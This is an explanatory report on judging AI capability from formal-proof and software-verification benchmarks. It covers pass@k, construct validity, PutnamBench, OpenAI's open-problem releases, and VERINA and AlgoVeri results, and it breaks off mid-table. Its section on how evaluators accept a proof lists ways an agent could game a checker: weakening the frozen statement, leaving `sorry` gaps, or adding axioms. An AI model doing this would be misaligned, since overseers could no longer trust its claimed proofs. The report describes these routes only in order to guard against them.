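# Assessing AI capability from performance on formal verification and software engineering tasks

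## What is being tested, and why proofs and code?

Researchers judge AI systems largely by setting them tasks and marking the results. They rely heavily on two kinds of task that a computer can mark. One is writing proofs in a formal language, including proofs that a program is correct. The other is software engineering, from writing a single function to repairing a large existing program. Scores on both are used to support claims about how capable current systems are and how fast they are improving. How well the scores support those claims depends on what the tests contain.

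### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, basing each new token on everything before it. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) describes how these models are usually trained. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across much of the public internet, then train it further to answer requests rather than merely continue them. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before answering, and they do better on multi-step problems when they write more of it.

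An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, ordinary software executes it, the output comes back to the model as text, and the model writes the next command, until it finishes or its budget runs out. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describe agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools in such a feedback loop, for instance to debug software. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, manages how much of the history the model sees and sets the limits. An agent's score therefore always depends on both the model and the scaffold. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold moved results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

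Scores also depend on the token budget, which caps how many tokens a system may use on a task (some evaluators cap model calls, time or money instead). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a low score at one tight budget can reflect the test's set-up more than the model's ability, and that such scores can understate ability by more as models advance. It recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing generations of models at matched budgets.

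A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, its inputs and a short description in English. The model writes the function, and a program then runs it against an average of 7.7 tests. If every test passes, the problem counts as solved.

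### One function, tested and proved

Take a function that returns the largest element of a list of integers. Here is a plausible attempt:

```
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

A tester might try the lists [3, 1, 2], [7] and [2, 9, 9, 4]. The function returns 3, 7 and 9, so all three tests pass. But on [-5, -2] it returns 0, which is not in the list, so the function is wrong. Testing a list of only negative numbers would have exposed the error, but no tester can try every input. There are 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, lists of just two 32-bit integers.

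A specification replaces the examples with a general statement. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P3*, use this same function as their running example. Their precondition, the condition on the input, is that the list is not empty. Their postcondition, the condition on the output m for a list xs, has two parts:

`m ∈ xs ∧ ∀ x ∈ xs, x ≤ m`

In words, m belongs to the list, and no element of the list exceeds m. Both conditions are necessary because a program could meet the first alone by returning the list's first element, and the second alone by always returning some enormous number. The statement doesn't specify how the program finds m.

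A proof then has to cover every non-empty list at once. Suppose the program works recursively: for a list of one element it returns that element, and for a longer list it returns the larger of the first element and the largest element of the rest. The one-element case is immediate. For a longer list, assume that the program gets the rest right. If the first element is at least as large as the rest's largest, the program returns the first element, which is in the list and which nothing exceeds. Otherwise it returns the rest's largest, which is also in the list and is larger than the first element. Since adding elements one at a time builds every non-empty list, the argument reaches all of them. (The faulty function above would fail here, because nobody can prove that 0 belongs to a list of negative numbers.)

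*Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms from logic to distinguish tests from formal verification. A checker is sound if it accepts only correct programs, and complete if it accepts all correct programs. Test suites are unsound. In the paper's example, a function for recognising primes is tested only on the number 3, so a program that answers "yes" for 3 and "no" for everything else passes. A formal verifier is sound with respect to the specification, as long as its own trusted code is correct, but it is incomplete. Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general-purpose program analyser that is both sound and complete. Benchmarks scored by tests therefore tend to accept some wrong programs, while those scored by a verifier tend to reject some correct programs whose proofs the verifier cannot complete.

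### Two kinds of verification tool

In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, the author usually writes a proof as a script of tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify". The tactics assemble a complete formal proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. According to Lean's reference manual, its kernel only checks proofs, so a bug in a tactic cannot get a false theorem accepted. Under this design, which the Rocq manual calls the de Bruijn criterion, the part that users must trust stays small and clearly separate however complex the proof assistant grows. This suits AI systems well because nobody has to trust the model that wrote the proof or know how the model found it.

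These proofs are long for what they establish. In the Lean code by Li and colleagues, the recursive function takes three lines and its proof about twenty. The difficulty of the proof also depends on how the program works. A shorter version goes through the list, keeping track of the largest value so far. It computes the same result, but the induction no longer follows the specification. The proof now requires a more general fact that holds for any starting value, which is then applied with the list's first element as the starting value. This fact is not in the specification, so a model that has already chosen the shorter program has to discover it.

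Dafny is a programming language, while Verus verifies programs written in Rust, a language for low-level software. In both, the programmer marks preconditions with `requires` and postconditions with `ensures`, and adds further annotations where the proof requires them. The tool translates the code and annotations into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that tries to prove such formulas automatically.

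Wilf and colleagues also give the largest-element function in Verus, using a loop that keeps a running maximum. The only proof text is a two-line loop invariant, a statement that must hold at the start of every pass. Here the invariant is that no element seen so far exceeds the running maximum and that the running maximum is one of those elements. The solver checks that the invariant is true before the first pass and that each pass preserves it. When the loop ends, the whole list has been seen, so the invariant is then the same as the postcondition.

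Writing two lines instead of twenty is a real saving, but it has drawbacks. The guide to Verus warns that solvers usually cannot carry out proofs by induction unaided, so harder programs still require work from the programmer. Failures are also ambiguous. According to the guide to Dafny, an error can mean that the code does not match its specification, or only that the tool could not prove that it does. Users must also trust more software, namely the translation and the solver, whereas a proof assistant's users trust a small kernel. Verus's developers do not plan to verify Verus itself or the compilers that turn Rust into machine code. For these reasons, scores in Dafny and Lean do not measure the same skill on the same scale, even when the underlying problems are the same.

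### Counting attempts

Language models choose their tokens partly at random, so the same model may fail a task and solve it on the next try. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate it, they run n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and count the successes c. Chen and colleagues give the formula

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The denominator counts all the ways to pick k of the n attempts, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. Their ratio is the chance that a random pick contains no success.

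Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a task, 3 succeed, and the evaluator wants pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them consist only of failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Computing 1 − 0.7^5 from the observed success rate of 0.3 would give 0.83 instead. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased and gives estimates that are too low on average. The benchmark's score is the average of the pass@5 values, calculated the first way, over all its tasks.

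The choice of k can greatly change a score. A system with a 1% chance of solving each task on any given attempt has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@128 of about 72%. Codex, the OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested in 2021, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. One developer's pass@128 therefore cannot be compared directly with another's pass@1, and no fixed conversion exists between them. The ranking of systems can also depend on k. Wilf and colleagues tested two systems on 274 Verus problems and found that they solved 24% and 34% with one attempt, but both solved 63% with ten.

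A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the attempt that worked. For proofs, the checker does this, and the user has the checker too, so failed attempts cost only money. For ordinary code, someone who needs a new program does not have the tests that a benchmark uses for grading. In the 2021 experiments, a further-trained version of Codex produced at least one correct function in 100 attempts for 77.5% of the problems. When the researchers selected one attempt per problem without the tests, by taking the one to which the model assigned the highest average probability, it was correct for 44.5% of the problems.

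Some benchmarks also allow repeated attempts with feedback. *VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) gave each model five tries at a task and showed it the verifier's error messages after each failure. Because the tries are not independent, the result is not a pass@5.

### Why evaluators favour proofs and code

Before automatic grading, evaluators of generated text relied on human judges or on rough measures of how closely the text resembled a reference answer. Resemblance works badly for code because countless different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of textual overlap. Running the program avoids this problem. It is also how programmers judge each other's code, it takes few resources, and anyone with the same tests can repeat it. Proof checking goes further because it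 needs no answer to compare with, so a kernel can grade a proof of a precise statement that nobody has proved before.

Automatic checking also makes these tasks easy to train on. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, each attempt receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This takes far more attempts than people could grade, but a proof checker can grade each one immediately. Yao notes that the reward in theorem proving is typically one for a finished proof and zero otherwise.

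Wilf and colleagues built a training loop of this sort around Verus. One model invents specifications and a second tries to write verified programs for them. The researchers then retrain the second model only on its verified solutions, which they regard as a simple method related to reinforcement learning. On 78 programming problems outside its training set, the resulting model solved 25.3% at the first attempt, compared with 11.3% when they trained on every solution without checking. But the gains were uneven, even within verified programming. Increasing the number of invented problems per round from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the score on those 78 problems from 21.8% to 32.0%, while the score on a verified version of HumanEval stayed at about 14%.

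If training works best where a computer can grade the results, AI may progress faster on proofs and code than on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It examined four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the time horizon, which is based on how long tasks take human experts. Models trained to reason at length improved two to three times as fast as the others. All three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming. The fourth, which allows a model only five submissions of working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, which Epoch AI tentatively attributes to developers not having trained models for that setting. Computers grade that measure too, so automatic grading alone does not seem to guarantee fast progress. The comparison is also limited because it covers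 only about a year of the fourth measure's results from before reasoning models and includes no measure devoted to work that is hard to check. It is reasonable to suspect that progress on such work is slower, but these data cannot confirm it.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed tests for traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In HumanEval, the task is to write short functions from English descriptions, the metric is the share of functions that pass the tests, and readers tend to take the phenomenon to be the ability to program.

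Automatic grading establishes only part of that chain. A kernel can establish that a proof about the largest-element function is correct, and so that the system has earned its point, but not whether a system that earns many such points could maintain a payroll program, or whether the benchmark's problems are a fair sample of the work people care about. Those are empirical questions that benchmark designers often leave open. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Official guidance is also at an early stage. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance by March 2026,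 the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

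## How well do AI systems prove mathematical theorems that a computer can check?

The best AI systems can now prove nearly every problem in the established competition mathematics benchmarks. Developers have therefore turned to unsolved problems, and in October 2026 OpenAI released results on several hundred of them. These results are more impressive than any competition score, but it is harder to measure capability with them.

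### Two collections of competition problems

miniF2F, which Zheng, Han and Polu introduced in 2021, contains 488 olympiad-style problems stated in formal languages. According to Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, some come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and two American school competitions, and others from MATH, a dataset of school-level competition problems. The difficulty varies a lot. An SMT solver, the kind of automatic tool behind Dafny and Verus, can solve many of them immediately.

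Tsoukalas and colleagues built PutnamBench as a harder test. They took problems from the 1962 to 2023 editions of the Putnam Competition, an undergraduate contest in North America, and translated them into formal statements by hand. The problems draw on university subjects such as analysis and abstract algebra. The benchmark's website, *PutnamBench*, lists 672 problems in Lean 4, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Coq. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) quotes the designers as saying that the median contestant typically scores zero out of 120.

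Some Putnam problems ask for a number or a formula, but a theorem has to state its answer. The formal versions described in Tsoukalas (2024) therefore keep the answer separate from the theorem, so an evaluator can either supply the answer and ask only for a proof or make the system find the answer too. The designers published no proofs, to reduce the risk that later models would train on them.

### How evaluators accept a proof

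A system's claim to have proved a theorem counts for nothing until the proof has passed several checks. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, describe the procedure that they used for EasyProver, a proving system they built around Lean:

1. The evaluator freezes the statement. The system may change only the body of the proof, and nothing up to the end of the theorem's statement. Otherwise an agent could weaken the theorem and prove something easier.
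2. The file must compile without gaps. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile. As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out, a single `sorry` in a minor lemma lets through everything that depends on that lemma.
3. The proof may use only permitted axioms. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a system that could add its own axioms could simply assume the theorem. Lean's three standard axioms include the axiom of choice. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, including those that enter through its lemmas.
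4. A separate program repeats the check. Lean Comparator compiles the finished file and lists its axioms, using a read-only copy of Lean that is independent of the one the agent used during its search.

Anyone with the same version of Lean and the same list of permitted axioms can repeat the last step. Developers can also publish challenge files, which contain the theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, so that outsiders can run Comparator on the developers' solution.

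Users still have to trust the kernel itself. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, notes that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept a false theorem, and may well have others. De Moura's *Lean* (2026) notes that users can export proofs and check them independently. A false theorem would then have to get past two different checkers. A later section covers deliberate attempts to cheat a proof checker.

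### From one problem to all 672

In July 2024, Tsoukalas reported that the methods tested so far had together solved one of the 640 problems then available in Lean. The table gives some later results. The results for Goedel-Prover-V2, Seed-Prover 1.5 and Goedel-Architect come from the comparison by Ganguly and colleagues.

| Date | System | Budget per problem | Problems proved |
|---|---|---|---|
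| August 2025 | Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs | 184 attempts | 13.0% |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5, also trained for Lean | not given | 87.9% of 660 |
| December 2025 | Aleph, fine-tuned for proofs about code | at most $377 spent | 637 of 672 (94.8%) |
| January 2026 | Aleph | at most $1,012 spent | 668 of 672 (99.4%) |
| June 2026 | Goedel-Architect, with guidance in natural language | 4 attempts | 597 of 672 (88.8%) |
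| August 2026 | Aleph | at most $1,469 spent | 672 of 672 (100%) |
| October 2026 | EasyProver, running Anthropic's Fable 5 without further training | one run | 669 of 672 (99.6%) |

The benchmark's live leaderboard also showed a full score in October 2026, with and without the answers supplied. miniF2F is equally close to saturated. Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 92.6% with 1,024 attempts per problem, and Goedel-Architect later reached 100%.

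The best published results went from about half the problems to nearly all of them in roughly six months. The table shows a steeper climb, from 13% to 88% in four months, but much of that apparent jump is a difference between two research groups' systems. The first version of Seed-Prover had already solved 50.4% of 657 problems in July 2025, slightly before Goedel-Prover-V2 appeared. *Aleph prover* (2025) gives Logical Intelligence's score for 22 December 2025, and the company added another 31 problems by 6 January. EasyProver's score nine months later was not a new high, but it is significant because a general-purpose model achieved it with no extra training in Lean.

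The budgets are not comparable either. An "attempt" by Goedel-Prover-V2 was one of many independent tries, whereas a single run of EasyProver can involve hundreds of agents. Aleph reached its full score only after retrying problems it had failed. Logical Intelligence first set a limit of $100 per problem, then reran the unsolved ones at $300 and $1,000, and finally allowed a further $500 each for the last few. On average, Aleph spent about $74 and six hours on each problem and submitted code to Lean 2,538 times. The slowest proof took 69 hours.

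While working on the benchmark, Aleph identified 28 problems, about 4% of the total, whose Lean statements did not match the English ones. The company's staff checked Aleph's proposed corrections, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all of them. Such an error can make a problem too easy, or impossible if the formal statement is false. Only three or four problems separate the leading systems, so their order on the leaderboard means very little.

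Contamination matters too, because solutions to old Putnam problems are widely available in ordinary mathematical prose. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that Fable 5 may have seen some of them, since its training cutoff is not public. The proofs would still be correct, but part of the task would become translating a remembered argument into Lean. New examinations provide cleaner evidence. *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that Axiom Math's system had solved 8 of the 12 problems by the end of the 2025 Putnam on 6 December and solved the other four over the following days. The first three each took 110 to 185 minutes and 6 to 8 million tokens. The system solved the eight problems with no published solutions to remember, so memory cannot explain most of the progress on PutnamBench.

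### How EasyProver searches for a proof

Yao describes two approaches to automated proving in Lean. The older one trains a model with reinforcement learning and combines it with a tree search, which tries possible proof steps and backtracks when they fail. The newer one gives a general-purpose model access to Lean's tools without training it further. EasyProver takes the newer approach and adds extensive scaffolding around the model.

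A parent agent starts on the theorem and can launch child agents to try another strategy or prove an auxiliary lemma. The children can launch more agents in turn. Each child starts with an empty context and a private copy of the project. It might fail dozens of times at a lemma, but it returns only its result, which may be a finished proof, a counterexample or a partial finding. The parent can then use the lemma without filling its limited context with the child's failed attempts. The parent also doesn't have to wait for every child to finish, so an early counterexample can redirect the search.

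The method resembles Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind programs that play Go. Those programs choose which branch to explore based on statistics, such as how often they have visited it and how well it has turned out. In EasyProver, the model instead reads what the children found and chooses which branch to pursue.

When an agent is stuck at some point in a proof, a second component, the prober, tries a batch of candidate tactics there in parallel and returns one that works. In one example from Ganguly and colleagues, the records of all the trials came to about 30,000 tokens, but only the successful tactic, about 30 tokens long, entered the agent's context.

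The hardest proofs used more than 300 sub-agents in one run, with up to 64 active at a time. To handle this much checking, the researchers built a service that spreads Lean requests across many machines. Loading Lean's mathematical library takes tens of seconds, but a machine that has already loaded it can check a piece of code in about 0.2 seconds. The search ends when a proof passes the acceptance procedure.

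With this system, Fable 5 also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam and all six of the 2026 IMO. Ganguly and colleagues did not test Fable 5 with Lean as an ordinary tool and without this system, nor did they remove the system's components one at a time. They explain that each such test would require another full run over the benchmarks.

As a result, nobody can tell from their paper how much of the 99.6% is due to the model. The indirect evidence is mixed. Yao compared a plain agent loop with two forms of tree search on software proofs. The better form of tree search solved more tasks of intermediate difficulty with fewer tokens, but the plain loop did better on the hardest tasks, where long uninterrupted work seemed to matter most. That suggests a strong model might do well on PutnamBench without such a harness. But a deliberately minimal agent that Requena and colleagues published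 in 2026 solved only 54.7% of the problems with one attempt each, though it differs from the system that scored 99.6% in more than its harness.

### Replacing a saturated benchmark

One replacement is lean-eval, a public leaderboard on the Lean website for statements that are difficult to formalize but usually not open problems. Its organisers prefer statements with a published informal proof, and Comparator checks the submissions automatically. The leaderboard tests whether a system can turn a human argument into a formal one, which is a narrower skill than finding the argument.

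AI systems have become much better at proving theorems in a form that a computer can check. In September 2026, an internal Anthropic model finished a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a 1995 account of the original argument by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that this was the last theorem left on a famous list of 100 formalization challenges, which had served as a benchmark for 20 years.

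The other replacement is unsolved problems. According to a timeline on the Lean website, Google DeepMind announced autonomous proofs of nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026. OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August, and by 21 September it had reported in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

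The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts presenting solutions or progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

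These figures imply a success rate of 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, including partial progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts complete solutions at 63% of the 372 problems, with special cases solved in another 27%. About 6% of the problems tried were therefore solved completely.

Either figure depends heavily on who chose the problems and how. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. An even earlier set of ten solutions came from about 500 attempted problems, a rate of 2%, if a rumour passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026) is correct. The lists of problems surely differed, so the change from 2% to 45% to 9% doesn't show that OpenAI's mathematical ability rose and then fell. A developer can raise its rate by leaving out problems that look hopeless or lower it by including them.

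A single proof that solves a famous problem shows that the system can produce such a proof given enough resources, however many other problems it failed on. The number of problems attempted does matter to someone who wants to know how likely the system is to solve the next one. Those problems would then have to be a fair sample of the ones this person cares about.

The cost figures are also incomplete. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. This is close to what Aleph cost to run on the harder Putnam problems. But OpenAI's average is per result, and it gives no separate figure for failures. If all 4,000 attempts cost the same, counting the failures would make the cost per problem solved or advanced about eleven times higher.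 At least one major result, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, also came outside the standard procedure and probably took far more computing.

### What unsolved problems can and cannot measure

Open problems are useful tests because a model can't have memorised a solution that doesn't exist, but this only holds if the problem is really unsolved. OpenAI staff once announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had only found existing papers with the solutions. The mathematician who ran the website listing the problems explained that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is a different ability from proving something new. The mistake is much less likely with famous problems, because many specialists know the literature on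 them well.

Open problems, however, provide no human baseline. Readers can compare a system's Putnam score with the scores of students who had the same questions and the same amount of time. For an open problem, they know only that no one has solved it so far, and nobody knows how many people tried or for how long. Specialists may have worked on a question from 1960 for generations, or a few people may have looked at it briefly.

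Open problems also don't provide a stable scale for comparing models. Once a model solves a problem and its developer publishes the proof, the problem is useless for testing later models. The remaining problems are probably harder on average, so a later model could be much better and still have a lower success rate. Developers could partly fix this by publishing a list of problems in advance, setting a fixed budget and reporting every failure. Competing models could then attempt the same list at the same time, though each list could be used only once.

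Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complains that outsiders know nothing about the October model's procedure, failure rate or training, and so cannot tell whether its ability extends beyond mathematics. He is too harsh about the failure rate, since OpenAI reported the number of problems tried. But his larger point seems right, because the results are overwhelming evidence of ability in mathematics but much weaker evidence of ability at work that no computer can check.

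### What a checked proof settles

When a proof checker's kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the permitted axioms, which for practical purposes settles whether the proof is correct. The alternative is human refereeing, which is slow for a collection as large as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

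According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but fewer had a machine-checked main theorem. Of 290 theorems with accompanying code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Leech and colleagues put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%.

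A similar gap appeared in December 2026, when OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted the proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The papers also state that infinitely many counterexamples exist, but the checked theorem does not cover that claim.

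Even when the code does state a main theorem, someone has to judge whether it is the theorem in the paper. Xena gives an example. Suppose a Lean file states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would be noticed, because no proof of the statement could compile. An error that made the statement weaker, say by adding an assumption that excludes the hard cases, would be more dangerous, because the proof would compile and the theorem would be true.

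How hard this judgement is depends on the definitions involved. The formal statement of OpenAI's result on the zeta function takes nine lines and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, so there is little to get wrong. By contrast, Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, has a statement that relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully. Xena treats the existence of a proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definitions had accidentally left out a group, the theorem would be false and Axiom's system could not have proved it. This argument is reassuring but incomplete, because a list with superfluous entries would still give a true but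 weaker theorem.

In November 2026 Xena reported that nobody had yet run these checks systematically on the October release, though the blog's author saw no reason to expect failures. Some of the obstacles are practical, such as a lack of computer memory. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and he ran out of memory trying to compile it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

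The kernel would also accept the same file whether a model wrote it alone in an hour or a team of mathematicians guided it for a month, so developers have to report separately what the humans and the model each did. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) says that at Axiom Math, researchers supply the problem in ordinary language, the system translates it into Lean and proves it, and human mathematicians write the explanation for publication. In some cases the system completed its part on an open research problem in about 24 hours without help. For the October release, OpenAI published the prompts behind only ten of the proofs. Outsiders cannot tell whether the prompts for the other results merely stated the problem or suggested a promising strategy, and either kind counts as a single prompt.

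## How well do AI systems prove that software is correct?

By October 2026, the best AI systems could settle nearly every theorem in several program-verification benchmarks that had looked very hard a year earlier. They still fail on many longer programs and on proofs that depend on the rest of a large codebase. The improvement came partly from better models and partly from better scaffolds and bigger budgets, and most published scores don't separate the effects of these factors.

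### What the tasks ask for

DafnyBench requires the least from the model. Its 782 Dafny programs already have code and a specification but lack proof annotations such as loop invariants. The model must restore enough annotations for Dafny to accept the program, while preserving the specification (Tan, 2026, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*).

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) gives the model only a specification. The model writes both the program and the proof that the program meets the specification, and it may change the program to make the proof easier. The researchers call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding" from an English description. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, with 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The specifications come from older verification benchmarks,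 ordinary coding problems and the documentation of mathematical software libraries. Language models translated many of them from one language to another.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) can also require an AI system to write the specification. It contains 189 tasks in Lean, each with an English description, reference code, a reference specification and tests. An evaluator can ask for the code, the specification or the proof separately while supplying the other parts, or ask for all three. CLEVER is a similar benchmark with 161 problems taken from HumanEval.

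### One VERINA task from description to proof

One VERINA task describes, in English, a function that removes the element at a given position from an array of integers. The function receives an array s and an index k, counted from zero. The reference code is a single call to a Lean library function, `eraseIdx!`. The precondition is that k is smaller than the size of s. The postcondition has three parts, given here in slightly simplified notation:

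```
size of result = size of s − 1
for i < k:                     result[i] = s[i]
for k ≤ i < size of result:    result[i] = s[i+1]
```

The array must become one element shorter, everything before position k must stay the same, and everything after it must move one place to the left.

The tests include both right and wrong answers. For the array [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k = 2, the right answer is [1, 2, 4, 5]. The wrong answer [1, 2, 4] violates the first part of the postcondition, [2, 2, 4, 5] the second, and [1, 2, 4, 4] the third. If a specification written by a model accepts any of these wrong answers, it is too weak.

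The theorem to prove is that for every array s and every valid k, the code's output satisfies all three parts. A proof can begin by replacing the function's name with its definition and splitting the goal in three. The first goal follows from the general fact that `eraseIdx!` shortens an array by one when the index is valid. The other two follow from the fact that elements before k keep their positions and later ones shift. The proof also has to show that every index is valid. In the third part, for example, i is less than the size of s minus one, so i + 1 is a valid index of s. The proof is accepted once the completed file passes the usual checks.

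This task is one of the easier ones, because the library already contains the facts the proof needs. If the code instead copied elements in a loop, the proof would need an invariant describing what the loop had copied so far. Other VERINA tasks have up to 38 lines of code and 62 lines of specification.

Ye and colleagues tested nine models in 2025, and OpenAI's o4-mini did best. With one attempt at each task, it wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and an adequate specification for 51.0%, but it completed only 3.6% of the proofs.

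### Comparing Dafny, Verus and Lean

In the main results that Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025, AI models solved 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. A task counted as solved if any of nine models solved it, and the best single model in each language solved far fewer. Each model had five tries, or ten on a hard set of big-number problems, and saw the checker's error messages after each failure.

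Part of the gap between these numbers comes from the tools, since Dafny and Verus hand much of the proof to a solver. Dafny's integers also have no upper limit, whereas those in Verus have a fixed size, so a Verus proof must rule out overflow. But the numbers are not a reliable ranking of the languages, because the scaffold showed the model the state of its Lean proof only five times, whereas a person writing one would look at it constantly.

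However, the tasks differ too, because a translated specification can be easier or harder than the original. One source, NumpyTriple, supplied 603 of the 2,361 Lean tasks in the main comparison. Its Lean versions use a new feature for reasoning about programs, and the nine models together solved 7.6% of them, compared with 78% of the Dafny versions. Without this source, the Lean score would rise from 27% to about 33%, while the Dafny score would barely change. Yao later reran part of the Lean benchmark with newer models, keeping only 423 tasks from three sources. Many of the excluded tasks had specifications that a language model had derived from informal documentation or Python code.

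*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed much of this difference by using the same expert-written contract in all three languages for each of 77 textbook algorithms and data-structure operations, including maximum flow and operations on red-black trees. The model being tested writes the algorithm and the proof. If the verifier accepts them, a language model judges whether the program implements the requested algorithm, since a slow sorting method satisfies the same specification as a fast one.

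| Test and system | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding benchmark, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Vericoding benchmark, best single model | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash, 15 rounds | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-OSS-120B, 10 runs of 15 rounds | 28.6% | 10.4% | 14.3% |

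Models still score much higher in Dafny when the contracts match across languages, so easier tasks don't fully explain its lead. GPT-5.3 Codex scored almost four times as high in Dafny as in Lean on the same algorithms. Whether Verus or Lean comes second depends on the model. Gemini-3 Flash scored three times as high in Verus as in Lean, whereas GPT-OSS-120B solved three more of the 77 problems in Lean than in Verus.

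Even AlgoVeri does not compare the languages on quite equal terms. To keep the contracts identical, Zhao and colleagues sometimes had to write Lean specifications in a style that doesn't suit Lean and can make the proofs harder. The models also had different difficulties in each language. In Dafny they usually produced valid code and could use the repair rounds to fix its logic, and Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its pass rate over 15 rounds. In Verus they often failed to write code that the tool could parse. In Lean they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes cited lemmas that didn't exist.

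### How quickly the scores rose

VERINA has the longest record of progress in Lean. The table combines results from the original study, from Tan, and from a comparison by Ganguly and colleagues, who built EasyProver, the multi-agent system described in the previous section.

| Date | System | Budget per task | Result on VERINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o4-mini | 1 attempt | 3.6% proved |
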